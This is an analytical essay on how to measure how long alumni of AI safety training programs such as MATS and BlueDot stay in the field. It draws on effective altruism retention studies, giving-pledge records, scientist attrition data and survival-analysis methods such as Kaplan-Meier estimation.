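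Admission rates give some idea of how selective programs are. BlueDot offered places to 76% of its applicants in 2022. MATS accepted about 15%, according to Kidd's reply to an Arb report. Kidd added that many of those rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with AI safety experience. By the time of the podcast, MATS was taking around 7% of the people who completed the application. A program this selective will pick people who were likely to find a safety job anyway, so its in-field share will be high even if the training adds little.

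BlueDot's course shows the same gap within a single group. Of the 342 people in that group, 36% are in the field, but BlueDot identifies only 20 (6%) as a set of people most of whom it believes would not be in the field without the course. That 6% is close to Arb's 8% for the camp. Nobody has made the equivalent estimate for Clay's nine fellowships, so comparing their 80% with Arb's 8% can't show which kind of program brings more people into the field.

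### Following the same people over time

Retention requires at least two observations of the same people, and BlueDot is the only one of these sources that checked a full list of participants for AI safety work at two dates. It published only the totals, though. The number in the field rose from 18 to 123, a net change of 105, and a net change can hide departures. If nine of the original 18 had left, 114 others must have joined to bring the total to 123. Both columns below fit BlueDot's totals:

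| At the start of the course | In early 2024 | If none of the 18 left | If nine of the 18 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the field | In the field | 18 | 9 |
| In the field | Outside | 0 | 9 |
| Outside | In the field | 105 | 114 |
| Outside | Outside | 219 | 210 |

Retention over the two years is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second. The totals are even consistent with all 18 having left.

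BlueDot's wording suggests the first column. It divides the 105 into 20 people who had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied and 85 who wanted one but weren't yet active. If those are 105 actual people who were outside the field in 2022, the other 18 of the 123 must be the original 18, all still there. But BlueDot never says they all stayed, and it may have just subtracted 18 from 123 and described the difference. If all 18 did stay, that is mildly good news about retention. At a leaving rate of 5% a year, the chance of all 18 staying for two years is about one in six. At 10% a year, it is about one in fifty.

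The eighteen people who were already working on AI safety in early 2022 aren't typical alumni. The newcomers matter more, and BlueDot's totals can't show how long they stay. Someone who found a safety job in late 2022 and quit a year later was outside the field at both dates, so they look the same in the totals as someone who never tried. BlueDot could fill in all four rows of the table from records it already has, but finding people who joined and left between the two dates would require another check during that period.

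MATS has contacted one small group of fellows twice, though by survey and interview rather than through public records. Sixteen people on the spring 2024 extension completed a survey when the extension ended, and about five months later MATS heard from 18. At most 16 people responded both times, and five months is too short for many of them to have left the field.

MATS's figure for alumni from before 2025 could have shown how the share working in the field changes over time, because the group's membership is fixed. A fall from 80% to 75% would mean that more of them had left the field than had entered it. MATS gave 80% in the fundraising appeal and again some months later in its call for autumn 2026. The share of alumni who had founded something was also the same both times, at 10%. The shares may not have changed, or MATS may have copied the earlier numbers.

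Looking people up twice can make classification errors look like career changes. Suppose 500 people are in the field at the first look-up and 25 of them (5%) leave before the second. If 5% of the 475 who stayed are misclassified as having left, another 24 people appear to have left, and attrition appears to be about 10%. Errors of that size would barely change an estimate of the share of people in the field, but they double the measured attrition rate. Stale profiles have the opposite effect, because they make some of the 25 who left appear to still be in the field. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

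Reading each profile as a job history can avoid some of this. LinkedIn profiles usually list the start and end months of past jobs, so a single look-up can show when a person entered the field and when they left. For example, a profile might list a fellowship in summer 2023, a research job at a safety nonprofit from October 2023 to March 2025, and a software job at a bank since April 2025. That person entered AI safety work in October 2023 and stayed for 18 months. The same reader classifies every job on the profile in one sitting, so a change in standards between two look-ups can't create a false departure.

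Job histories still have gaps, because people leave out short jobs and ones that ended badly. It is also harder to find out which team someone was on three years ago than which team they are on now. Independent research is especially hard to date, since people can list it as ongoing long after their last grant has run out. Still, checking job histories is the quickest way to get a real retention figure for the fellowships. Checking them for the roughly 129 people whom Clay judged to be outside the field would separate those who had held a safety job and given it up from those who never found one.

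## How long people stay in comparable movements and professions

Measuring ten-year retention requires people who entered the field at least ten years ago, and AI safety has hardly any. Only a few dozen people worked on it full time in 2017. MATS took its first fellows in late 2021, so its earliest alumni are only now reaching five years. Longer records have to come from other groups. The closest is effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and through which many people came to AI safety. Scientists are a more distant comparison, but researchers have followed far more of them for far longer. Most of the people in these studies started before 2020, and the results apply to today's fellows only as far as the groups are similar.

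### Acquaintances, founders and retreat guests

*Empirical data on value drift* (2018) covers 38 people whom Joey Savoie had met about five years earlier, during Savoie's first year in the effective altruism movement. They had all called themselves effective altruists for at least six months, acted on it (such as by taking a giving pledge or running a local group), and kept in touch well enough for Savoie to know what became of them. Savoie sorted them by dedication. The "50% donors" put the movement first in most of their decisions, whether or not they gave away half their income. The "10% donors" took it into account but put other priorities first.

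Five years later, 9 of the 16 people in the more dedicated group (56%) and 8 of the 22 in the other (36%) had kept their level of dedication. Savoie writes that about 30% and 60% drifted, but the counts give 44% and 64%. The gap between the groups is therefore 20 points, which could easily be due to chance with so few people.

Savoie later estimated that about three quarters of the seven who left the higher level had moved down to the lower level, so only roughly two of the 16 had left the movement altogether. The loss over five years is 44% if you count people who became less involved and about 12% if you count only those who left. A study of AI safety alumni would also have to decide whether to count a full-time researcher who goes down to one day a week as a loss. Savoie also suspected that the list understated losses, having tended to befriend dedicated people and lose touch with those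 who drifted away.

A commenter under the same post looked at the 17 people on the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2011 team, then a group of student volunteers, and judged that about three quarters were still highly dedicated six and a half years later. Two years after that, another commenter saw no further change and took this as a sign that departures slow down. Someone pointed out in reply that one of the 17 had since stopped identifying with the movement. That is consistent with the earlier leaving rate, since four departures in six and a half years is about 4% a year, which predicts about one more among the remaining 13 over two years. One of the people listed as "unknown" had also gone back to work for the Centre. With only 17 people, one departure can determine whether the leaving rate appears to have fallen to zero or stayed the same.

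In 2020 Benjamin Todd, who then ran 80,000 Hours, reviewed these samples and added new ones. He counted people as dropouts only if they had stopped both engaging with the movement and doing work that its members commonly consider high-impact. The best of the new samples was the guest list of a weekend retreat that the Centre ran in 2014, which had 69 names. Todd's team counted guests as still involved if their involvement was at least equal to keeping a pledge to give away a tenth of their income. About 10 of the 69 (14%) had dropped out in six years.

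The list also recorded who had spoken at the retreat, which gave Todd a measure of engagement in 2014 that couldn't be affected by what people did later. Only one of the 24 speakers had dropped out, compared with about nine of the other 45 guests (20%). If the ten dropouts had been a random selection of the 69 guests, there would have been about a 7% chance of one or none being a speaker, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Twenty of the 24 speakers were working at effective altruism organizations by 2020, so their jobs may have kept them in the movement as much as their commitment did.

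Todd's overall estimates, as *Retention in EA* (2021), a comparison by the Centre for Effective Altruism, sets them out, run from 10% to 40% over five years:

| Type of person | Estimated loss over five years |
|---|---|
| Highly engaged, enthusiastic and socially integrated | 10% |
| Among the 2,000 most engaged members | 20% |
| Engaged by their own account but not socially integrated | 30% |
| Has taken a giving pledge but is not otherwise involved | 40% |

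These estimates are judgments informed by the samples, and Todd called them "not especially robust". They include people who became less involved without leaving. They also depend on the movement continuing in its current form, and Todd warned that no major scandal had yet tested the movement. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by one of the movement's biggest donors, collapsed two years later.

Todd also warned against assuming that people would keep leaving at the early rate. Someone who has been involved for one year is much more likely to leave in the next year than someone who has been involved for ten, so Todd guessed that the losses in years five to ten would be 50% to 75% of those in the first five. The samples only slightly supported this. Most members were under 35, so few had reached the age when people often have children or buy a house.

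### Why one survey gave both 60% and 16%

In 2019 Peter Hurford used several rounds of the EA Survey, a questionnaire for anyone who identifies with effective altruism, to estimate what share of people stay in the movement. He got about 60% with one method and about 16% with another.

The lower figure comes from matching email addresses. Of the people who gave an address in 2015, 16% appeared under the same address in 2017, and 15% in 2018. Hurford's summary describes the 16% as retention after four to five years, but those two surveys were only two years apart. To produce a match, a person has to stay in the movement, fill in the survey again and type the same address:

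share matched = share who stayed × share of those who answer again × share of those who give the same address

If 60% stayed, half of them answered again, and half of those gave the same address, the share matched would be 15%. The matches over a single year show that many people who stayed were missed. Only 27% of those who gave an address in 2017 reappeared in 2018, and nearly three quarters of the movement is unlikely to have quit in a year.

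The higher figure doesn't follow individuals at all. About 1,500 people took the survey in 2014, and in 2018, 885 respondents said they had joined in 2014 or earlier, which is 59% of 1,500. But the 885 could include many people who belonged to the movement in 2014 and skipped that year's survey. What the method measures is:

ratio of the two counts = share who stayed × (response rate in 2018 ÷ response rate in 2014)

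The ratio equals the share of people who stayed only if the survey reached the same fraction of the movement both times. If it reached 50% in 2014 and 75% in 2018, the true share would be 39%. If its reach fell from 50% to 40%, the true share would be 74%. Hurford put the most weight on 60%, and a commenter argued that this was more likely too low than too high, because people tire of filling in the same survey. The 60% is the better of the two estimates, but it covers everyone from staff to casual supporters and could be wrong by 15 points or more.

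In a 2021 analysis, the Centre for Effective Altruism measured how many people automatic matching misses. It started with 129 people who had attended an online conference in 2020 and listed an effective altruism organization as their employer. Software searched for them in the following year's records of events, forum log-ins, donations and online courses, and in the 2020 EA Survey, and found 70%. A staff member then looked up the other 39 by hand. Sixteen still had the same job, five had moved to another organization in the movement, and the staff member personally knew eight more to be involved. Three had only ever been volunteers, one could not be traced, and six seemed to have left. Automatic matching had suggested that 30% left in about a year, but the hand check found that about 5% did.

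Six departures among 129 people are consistent with a leaving rate of about 2% to 10%. The Centre calculated that it would need 185 people to detect a doubling of the rate from 5% to 10%. It was considering other measures and leaned toward tracking the people who used its services instead. MATS takes about 100 fellows at a time, so a doubling of the leaving rate could go unnoticed in any one cohort.

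### Churches, vegetarians and Freedom Summer

*Retention in EA* compared effective altruism with three other movements to judge how well it retains people. Its author spent a day on this and wasn't very happy with any of the comparisons, but the underlying studies provide some information about engagement.

One study surveyed young adults who had belonged to youth groups at Southern Baptist megachurches. Of those it classed as the most engaged in their teens, 42% no longer reported high involvement, but only 8% had fallen below moderate involvement (roughly monthly church attendance). Among ordinary attenders, 58% no longer reported high involvement and 26% had fallen below moderate. However, almost everyone in the study still had some contact with a church, because it recruited through church mailing lists and Facebook groups.

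People give up vegetarianism faster than they leave effective altruism. One estimate is that people stay vegetarian for 3.9 to 7.2 years on average. If the same share stops every year, 53% to 77% stop within five years. The summary table in *Retention in EA* mistakenly gives the yearly rate, 14% to 26%, instead of the five-year rate. The summary's conclusion that effective altruism retains people no better than vegetarianism depends on this error.

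The longest follow-up concerns Freedom Summer, a 1964 civil rights project in which student volunteers faced severe violence and several were murdered. Researchers compared the volunteers with applicants who had withdrawn before it began. About 20 years later, 48% of the volunteers and 33% of those who had withdrawn were active in some social movement. Taking part may have kept the volunteers in activism, or they may have been more committed from the start.

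### How many people keep a giving pledge

Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities until they retire. Its records cover thousands of people year by year, which none of the other effective altruism studies do. Its first estimate, in 2014, was that 5.8% of members stopped giving or stopped replying each year. Hurford calculated that 74% would remain after five years at that rate.

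The later records look much worse. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, pooled people who pledged between 2013 and 2023 and fitted a curve to the share who recorded any donation in each year:

share recording a donation = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52ᵗ

Here *t* is the number of years since the pledge. The curve starts at 59.4% in the first year, falls to 44% in the second, 36% in the third and 29% five years after the pledge, and then hardly changes. It is closer to an in-field share than to a retention rate, because its base includes the roughly 40% who recorded nothing in the first year and may never have started. If everyone who recorded later had also recorded in the first year, about half of those who started would still be recording after five years.

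The curve's formula guarantees that it levels off, so the flat part needs separate evidence. Giving What We Can's published raw figures for its oldest cohorts, which Whitfield left out of the curve, provide some evidence. Of the 94 people who pledged in 2011, 59 recorded a donation in the first year, 31 did five years after pledging, and 28 did after twelve years. The donors may not be the same people each year, but their number fell by only three between the last two of those points. This is one of the few groups anyone has followed for over a decade.

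People who record no donations may still be giving. About 65% of people who had pledged before 2023 recorded nothing that year. Giving What We Can surveyed a sample of them, and about one in ten replied. Of the 48 respondents, 28 said they had given. Whitfield didn't trust that result and followed up with 50 people who hadn't answered the survey. Six of them gave a figure, which was zero in every case, and two others said they had donated but didn't say how much. Whitfield roughly estimated that 5% of those with no recorded donations had given, which means that about 40% of all pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023.

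Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, found that people stop keeping the pledge faster than the organization had previously estimated, though the summary doesn't include a figure for the change. Those who keep it give more over time. Retention was much higher among people who took a temporary trial pledge before the full one. In earlier records, only about 10% of trial pledgers had gone on to the full pledge, so the trial probably filters out people who would otherwise have taken the full pledge and soon dropped it. A fellowship may do the same for AI safety, in which case alumni who take a job afterwards have already passed the point at which many people would leave.

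### Scientists who stop publishing

*Quantifying attrition in science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) is the largest study of how long people stay in research. It followed 142,776 scientists who first published in 2000 and 232,843 who first published in 2010, in 38 mostly wealthy OECD countries. The scientists worked in medicine, engineering, mathematics and the natural sciences, and each had at least two publications. Kwiek and Szymula counted scientists as leaving when they stopped publishing, using records up to 2022.

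Of those who started in 2000, 71.3% of men and 67.7% of women were still publishing after five years. After ten years the shares were 54.0% and 48.7%, and after 19 years they were 33.6% and 29.4%. The 2010 cohort left faster, and the gap between men and women nearly disappeared. About 64% of both were still publishing after five years and about 42% after nine, compared with 55% of the 2000 cohort at nine years.

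The tables in the study also give the number of people who left each year, from which the leaving rate follows directly. Here it is for men and women together, beside the rate implied by the curve for pledgers:

| Left after year | Pledgers who started 2013–2023 | Scientists who started in 2000 | Scientists who started in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 18% | 8% | 9% |
| 3 | 11% | 8% | 10% |
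| 5 | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| 9 | under 1% | 5% | 11% |
| 12 | – | 5% | – |
| 19 | – | 7% | – |

Scientists' leaving rate is low in the first year partly because the study excludes anyone who published once and quit. After that, the 2000 cohort follows the pattern Todd would expect, with a leaving rate that peaks at 8.0% in the third year and falls to 4.5% in the twelfth. But the 2010 cohort lost between 9% and 11% of its remaining members every year from the second to the ninth, with no sign of slowing.

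Both cohorts' rates of leaving rise toward the end of the records, in the years just before 2019, which suggests a fault in the measurement. Someone who published in 2018 and then took a five-year break counts as having left, while someone who took the same break a decade earlier had time to come back. The late rise is therefore weak evidence that experienced scientists become more likely to leave. But the 2010 cohort's rate was already 9% to 10% in its second, third and fourth years, so the end of the records can't explain why it didn't fall after that.

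### What carries over to AI safety

People can leave a field of work without leaving the movement around it. By Todd's definition, someone who leaves alignment research for a job at a bank and donates a tenth of their salary hasn't dropped out. The Centre used a similarly lenient standard for its 95% figure. It counted 90 of the 129 people as retained because they had appeared in its records, and reading one forum post while logged in was enough, whatever their current job. Both figures probably overstate how many people would stay in AI safety work. Other measures understate it, since a researcher can stop answering the EA Survey, or join a company that publishes little, and still work on safety.

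If you count only complete departures, the small effective altruism samples agree fairly well, each losing between 2% and 3% of people a year. Savoie's more dedicated acquaintances lost about 12% in five years, the retreat guests 14% in six, and the 2011 team, by Todd's recount, 18% in nine. But all three samples come from the same small community and probably share some members, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They also consist of people who were unusually engaged or who knew the person counting them. Fellows who move to another city for MATS may resemble the retreat's speakers, but someone who took a 30-hour online course is more like Todd's pledger who isn't otherwise involved, for whom the estimated loss is four times as high.

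The job market has also changed. Todd expected better pay and greater respectability to keep more people in effective altruism, and AI safety has gained both. But companies that build AI will also pay for many of the skills safety researchers have, so higher demand can draw people out of the field as well as into it. Working conditions seem to matter a great deal in science. Among women who began publishing in medicine in 2000, 72% in Portugal were still publishing after ten years, compared with 42% in Germany, and greater devotion to research seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

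Fast growth is another reason not to apply the early members' figures to today's entrants. Four years after pledging, half of Giving What We Can's 2011 cohort were still recording donations, compared with about 30% of those who pledged from 2013 onward. The later, larger cohort of scientists also left faster than the earlier one. AI safety has grown so fast since 2017 that nearly everyone in it is a recent entrant, and the people who joined when it was obscure may have been unusually committed.

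The finding that more engaged people are more likely to stay holds up best against these objections. It appears among the retreat guests, the churchgoers and the Freedom Summer applicants, and more weakly among Savoie's acquaintances. Each result is weak by itself, but the pattern is the same across very different groups. None of the results shows that making someone more engaged would make them stay.

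It is less certain that the leaving rate falls with time. The pledge records support this strongly, and the data on scientists who started in 2000 support it moderately. The effective altruism samples are too small to settle the question, and the data on scientists who started in 2010 contradict it. A falling rate still seems more likely than a constant one in AI safety, especially among people who enter without having tried the work first.

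Even where the leaving rate does fall over time, individuals may be as likely to leave as when they started. If half of a group of 100 people each have a constant 20% chance of leaving in any year and the other half a constant 2% chance, the group's leaving rate starts at 11%. After five years, about 16 people from the first half and 45 from the second remain, and the rate is about 7%. After ten years it is about 4%. The rate falls because the people more likely to leave make up a shrinking share of those who remain. If this happens in AI safety, a program that persuades a wavering graduate to stay for one more year gains a year of work, but doesn't make the graduate less likely to leave the year after.

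## How short follow-up distorts retention figures

About three quarters of the 631 MATS participants joined after the summer 2023 cohort, so they have had less than three years to leave the field, and some have had only a few months.

If someone is still working in the field when a study ends, the researchers know how long that person has stayed so far but not how long they will stay in total. Statisticians call this censoring. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, describes several forms of censoring, each with a counterpart among alumni. A patient may still be well when the study closes, just as an alumnus may still have the same safety job. Researchers may lose touch with a patient or an alumnus. They may also know that something changed between two checks but not when, as when an alumnus worked at a safety nonprofit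 at one yearly check and at a bank at the next.

A single percentage also leaves out the dates that researchers do have. In a lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues use as an example, 81% of the patients who received only radiotherapy relapsed, compared with 69% of those who also had chemotherapy. The difference in timing was proportionally larger, with a median time before relapse of 232 days in the first group and 402 in the second.

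### A retention curve worked out by hand

Suppose ten alumni entered AI safety work at different times, and their program checks on them in December 2026. A plus sign marks a stay that may still be going on.

| Person | Entered | Last known status | Months in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | September 2025 | Left in March 2026 | 6 |
| B | March 2026 | Still in the field | 9+ |
| C | January 2024 | Left in March 2025 | 14 |
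| D | June 2025 | Still in the field | 18+ |
| E | February 2023 | In the field in October 2024, no reply since | 20+ |
| F | September 2022 | Left in September 2024 | 24 |
| G | June 2024 | Still in the field | 30+ |
| H | August 2022 | Left in June 2025 | 34 |
| I | June 2023 | Still in the field | 42+ |
| J | June 2022 | Still in the field | 54+ |

Four of the ten are known to have left, so the program could report three-year retention of 60%, but that would count B as a three-year success after only nine months. Dropping everyone whose status at three years is unknown leaves four people who left (A, C, F and H) and two who stayed (I and J), or 33%. This is too low, because A counts as a departure despite having entered only 15 months before the check, while B and D, who entered at around the same time and stayed, don't count at all. Averaging the completed stays is even worse, because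 it gives 19.5 months and leaves out people still in the field, such as J, who has stayed for 54 months so far.

The standard solution comes from a 1958 article by Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier. Each time someone leaves, you work out what fraction of the people still under observation stayed, then multiply these fractions together:

retention at time *t* = product of (*n* − *d*) ÷ *n* over every departure up to *t*

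Here *n* is the number of people in the field and under observation just before the departure, and *d* is the number who leave at that point. For the ten alumni, it goes like this:

| Month | In the field and under observation | Left | Fraction who stayed | Retention since entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 14 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 79% |
| 24 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 63% |
| 34 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 42% |

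B is counted among the ten people at month 6 but not among the eight at month 14, because B's record ends before then. The end of a record doesn't lower the curve, but later departures are measured as a share of a smaller group. Each person is counted for exactly as long as the program knows they were in the field. The resulting estimate of three-year retention is 42%.

*Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis et al., 2021) applies the same method to ten hypothetical hospital patients and explains its assumptions. People whose records stop early must be as likely to have the event later as those who remain under observation. People who joined the study early and those who joined late must be equally likely to have the event. The researchers must also know when each event happened. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI safety alumni.

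E's case shows how much the first assumption matters. If E stopped replying because they left the field in October 2024, three-year retention is 35%. If E is still in the field but ignores email, it is 49%. Chance matters even more with so few people. The usual 95% confidence interval around the 42% estimate runs from roughly 7% to 75%, so a real study would need far more than ten alumni.

The end of the curve is especially unreliable. It is flat at 42% between months 34 and 54, but only two people were under observation at the start of that period and only one at the end. The flat section therefore doesn't show that people who stay for the first three years never leave. Clark and colleagues suggest cutting a curve off before the number of people under observation gets that small.

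### Why growth makes retention look better

Most programs don't publish a curve. They publish one percentage for all their alumni, and if the program is growing, that percentage mostly describes recent ones. Suppose 30 people from a program's first cohort entered the field, then 60 from the next and 120 from the one after, and that every cohort keeps 85% of its remaining members each year. The program checks on them after three, two and one years:

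| Entrants | Years since entry | Share still in the field | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 61% | 18.4 |
| 60 | 2 | 72% | 43.4 |
| 120 | 1 | 85% | 102.0 |
| 210 | 1 to 3 | 78% | 163.8 |

The calculation behind the last row is (30 × 0.85³ + 60 × 0.85² + 120 × 0.85) ÷ 210. The program could truthfully say that it has existed for three years and that 78% of its entrants are still in the field. Most readers would take 78% as the three-year retention rate, which is 61%. The average entrant joined the field only 1.6 years ago.

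The gap widens if growth continues. If each cohort were double the size of the last, the pooled figure would never fall below about 74%, even after ten years, when only 20% of the first cohort would remain. When growth stops, the figure drops. With three more cohorts of 120, it would fall from 78% to 64% solely because the mix of old and new alumni had changed, but people would probably look for a problem in the program's selection or the job market.

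Epidemiologists make the same mistake early in an outbreak if they divide deaths so far by cases so far, because some recent patients who will die haven't died yet. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) describes an epidemic in which cases double every two weeks and deaths appear three weeks after the cases do. Cases double one and a half times during that delay, so the apparent death rate is too low by a factor of about 2.8 (2 to the power of 1.5). Similarly, if a training program's intake doubled every year and everyone who was going to leave did so two years after entry, the apparent departure rate would be a quarter of the true rate.

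The simplest remedy Lipsitch and colleagues give is to analyze only people who have been followed for long enough. For three-year retention, that leaves the first 30 entrants, and an estimate that is correct on average but very imprecise. The Kaplan-Meier method uses everyone's data. It estimates first-year retention from all 210 entrants, second-year retention from the about 77 members of the older cohorts who remained after one year, and third-year retention from the about 22 members of the oldest cohort who remained after two. Each rate is 85%, and multiplying them gives a three-year retention of 61%.

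The method works here because all three cohorts lose members at the same rate. If the newest cohort had lost 25% in its first year instead of 15%, the method would give a three-year retention figure of 57%. That would match neither the oldest cohort, which retained 61%, nor the newest, which would retain 42% after three years if it kept losing 25% of its remaining members each year.

Pooling people who joined in different years can also make future retention look worse than it will be. Fader and Hardie (2010), in *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting*, imagine a company that gains 10,000 subscribers a year. A third of them have a 90% chance of renewing each year and the rest have a 50% chance. In the latest year 69% of all subscribers renewed, but 80% of those who had joined first did, because most of the subscribers in that group with a 50% chance had already left. An analyst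 who assumed that 69% would renew every year would value the existing subscribers at $4.9 million, when they are worth $7.9 million. A young AI safety program could make the same error by projecting last year's leaving rate over whole careers. If people mostly leave early, that rate will be unusually high because so many of the program's entrants are recent.

### One early figure, three futures

Even a correct two-year figure says little about how many career-years a program's entrants will provide. Suppose a program has measured retention properly and found that 80% of entrants are still in the field after two years. The expected number of career-years up to some horizon, such as 20 years, is the area under the survival curve:

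career-years = ∫ *S*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *t* = 20

Here *S*(*t*) is the share of entrants still in the field *t* years after entry. If 80% of entrants remain in the field throughout a given year, that year adds 0.8 career-years per entrant. Medical statisticians call the same quantity *Restricted mean survival time*, and a paper with that title recommends it for clinical trials. "Restricted" means the count stops at the horizon, so a 35-year career counts as 20 years.

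The first possible future is a constant leaving rate. The curve is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*), with λ = −ln(0.8) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.112

and the area under it is

(1 − e^(−20λ)) ÷ λ ≈ 8.0 career-years

In this case about 10.6% of the remaining entrants leave every year.

Alternatively, 75% of entrants might never leave, while the other 25% leave fast. Since 80% remain after two years, only a fifth of the fast leavers can still be there, which fixes their rate:

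*S*(*t*) = 0.75 + 0.25 × e^(−μ*t*), with μ = ln(5) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.805

career-years = 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × (1 − e^(−20μ)) ÷ μ ≈ 15.3

Or the leaving rate might rise steadily, perhaps because people tire of the work or get better offers as they gain experience. The Weibull distribution, a standard tool for this sort of problem, has a shape parameter that sets whether the rate falls (below 1), stays constant (1) or rises (above 1). With a shape of 2 it rises in a straight line from zero:

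*S*(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/η)²), with η = 2 ÷ √(−ln 0.8) ≈ 4.23

career-years ≈ η × √π ÷ 2 ≈ 3.8

The last formula gives the area under the whole curve. Stopping at year 20 makes no visible difference because almost nobody is left by then.

| Years since entry | Constant leaving rate | 75% never leave | Rising leaving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 86% | 95% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 57% | 75% | 25% |
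| 10 | 33% | 75% | under 1% |
| 20 | 11% | 75% | 0% |
| Career-years over 20 years | 8.0 | 15.3 | 3.8 |

The best case yields four times as many career-years as the worst, and all three cases fit the program's data. The two observed years contribute between 1.7 and 1.9 career-years in every case, so nearly all of the difference comes from the 18 unobserved years. The steep rise looks the least likely of the three, given what happened to the pledgers and scientists, but a less extreme rise is possible.

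Health economists constantly face this problem because they have to estimate a drug's lifetime benefit from a trial that lasted a few years. *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* (Latimer and Adler, 2022) shows several standard curves that fit the same trial data well but diverge widely afterward. When the committee that advises England's health service on new medicines looked at one cancer drug, it found four approaches credible, and their estimates of the benefit ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 years of healthy life per patient. For another treatment, the committee had to consider models in which a certain share of patients are cured, much like the 75% who never leave the field, and the estimated share varied by 35 percentage points depending on the model. Latimer and Adler think it may be impossible to estimate such a share reliably from short-term data. A program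 with two years of follow-up should be just as cautious about claiming that most of its entrants will stay in the field for good.

A close fit to the early years doesn't help much in choosing a curve to project retention. Fader and Hardie (2007), in *How to Project Customer Retention*, used 12 years of records from a subscription business and tried to predict the last five years from the first seven. A straight line underestimated the share of customers remaining in year 12 by 81%, and a curve with a constant leaving rate underestimated it by 30%. A quadratic curve fitted the first seven years almost perfectly, but it overestimated year 12 by 92% and showed the share of remaining customers rising in later years, as if customers who had left were returning.

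Their own model missed by only 4%. It assumes that each customer has a fixed chance of leaving every year and that this chance varies from customer to customer, as in the two groups of 50 people described earlier, but with a smooth spread in place of two types. The retention rate in year *t* is

(β + *t* − 1) ÷ (α + β + *t* − 1)

where α and β describe the spread. Setting α to 1 and β to 8 gives 80% retention after two years, with a leaving rate that falls from 11% in the first year to 6% in the tenth. Over 20 years that comes to about 10.0 career-years, compared with 8.0 at a constant rate, though the two curves differ by less than a point after one year. But this model can't produce a leaving rate that rises, so it would do badly if AI safety turned out to resemble the scientists who started in 2010.

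The dates of early departures help somewhat. In each of the three futures, 20 of 100 entrants leave within two years. About 11 of those 20 leave in the first year if the rate is constant, about 14 if most people never leave, and about five if the rate is rising. A program that records the month of each departure could therefore get an early warning of a rising rate, although it would struggle to distinguish the other two futures. By year five the differences are large enough that even one small cohort could rule out at least one of the futures. Of 30 entrants, you would expect about 17 to remain if the rate is constant, 23 if most people never leave, and seven if the rate is rising.

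### People who enter late

Although short follow-up mostly makes results look too good, it can also make a program look too weak, because some alumni need years to enter the field. An undergraduate may take a course and then spend two more years finishing a degree, and someone in mid-career may need a long time to find an opening. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article, draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were making substantial efforts to join the field. A follow-up at the time of the interviews would probably have counted most of them as outside the field, just like people who had lost interest.

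Suppose that of 100 people who finish a program, 30 start safety work at once, 20 start after two years and 15 start after four. Every year, 10% of those in the field leave. After six months, 28 of the 100 work in AI safety. After four years, 51 do, even though 14 of the first 50 entrants have left. The six-month figure misses more than half of the people who will eventually enter the field. The four-year total hides the departures because the 15 newest entrants offset them.

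Checking early understates how many people enter the field and overstates how many of them will stay. These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different measures. A program that wants to know both has to measure entry from the date each person finishes the program, and retention from the date they enter the field. If it measured retention from the end of the program, the 15 people who started work in year four would join the count partway through, and their first year in the job would be grouped with other people's fifth.

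The eighteen-month check that Thomas-Walters proposed would catch most people who take a long time to find a job, but it would still miss those who go on to a doctorate unless the program classifies them by thesis topic. It would also miss anyone who was out of work at the time. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Labor Force Transitions of U.S.-Trained Doctoral Scientists and Engineers*, found that 10% of women in the early years after a science doctorate were not working in 2015 or 2017, but 60% of that group had a job in 2019. Among men, 4% were not working in 2015 or 2017, and 82% of that group had a job by 2019. Because many absences are temporary, a program shouldn't count someone as having left the field just because they were out of work at one check.

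### Extensions, grants and lost contacts

An extension can postpone departures until after a program's last follow-up. Suppose that of 60 entrants, 20 have ordinary jobs and 40 have a place on a 12-month extension. In the first ten months, two of the jobholders leave, but nobody on the extension does, because they have an income and a place to work. When the extension ends, 12 of the 40 can't find another position in the field and leave. Retention is 97% at month 10 and 77% at month 14. A program that checked at month 10 and assumed people would keep leaving at the same rate would predict 89% retention after three years, but actual retention would fall below that within four months.

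Grants can also keep alumni in the field until the money runs out, but their end dates vary, so the drop in retention is harder to spot. MATS reported that about five months after its spring 2024 extension, 61% of its fellows were working full time on AI safety and 33% were pursuing independent research. Some of the independent researchers were probably living on grants that would run out within a year or so. A program should therefore record who pays each person and until when, and start measuring retention when its own funding ends, so that the length of its grants doesn't distort the figure.

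Alumni who leave the field may also be less likely to answer surveys, which would violate the Kaplan-Meier method's assumption that people who stop replying have the same prospects as everyone else. Clark and colleagues give the example of a patient who withdraws from a trial because the drug is making them ill.

Suppose a program has 100 entrants and ten leave in the first year. At the second yearly check, the program can't reach 20 of the remaining 90, and it finds that seven of the other 70 have left. The method gives two-year retention of 81% (0.9 × 0.9). If 14 of the 20 missing people had left, the true figure would be 69%. The true figure must be between 63% and 83%, and the estimate is near the top of that range because it assumes that 18 of the 20 stayed. Clark and colleagues note that the bias is small when only a few people are missing.

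### How to follow alumni properly

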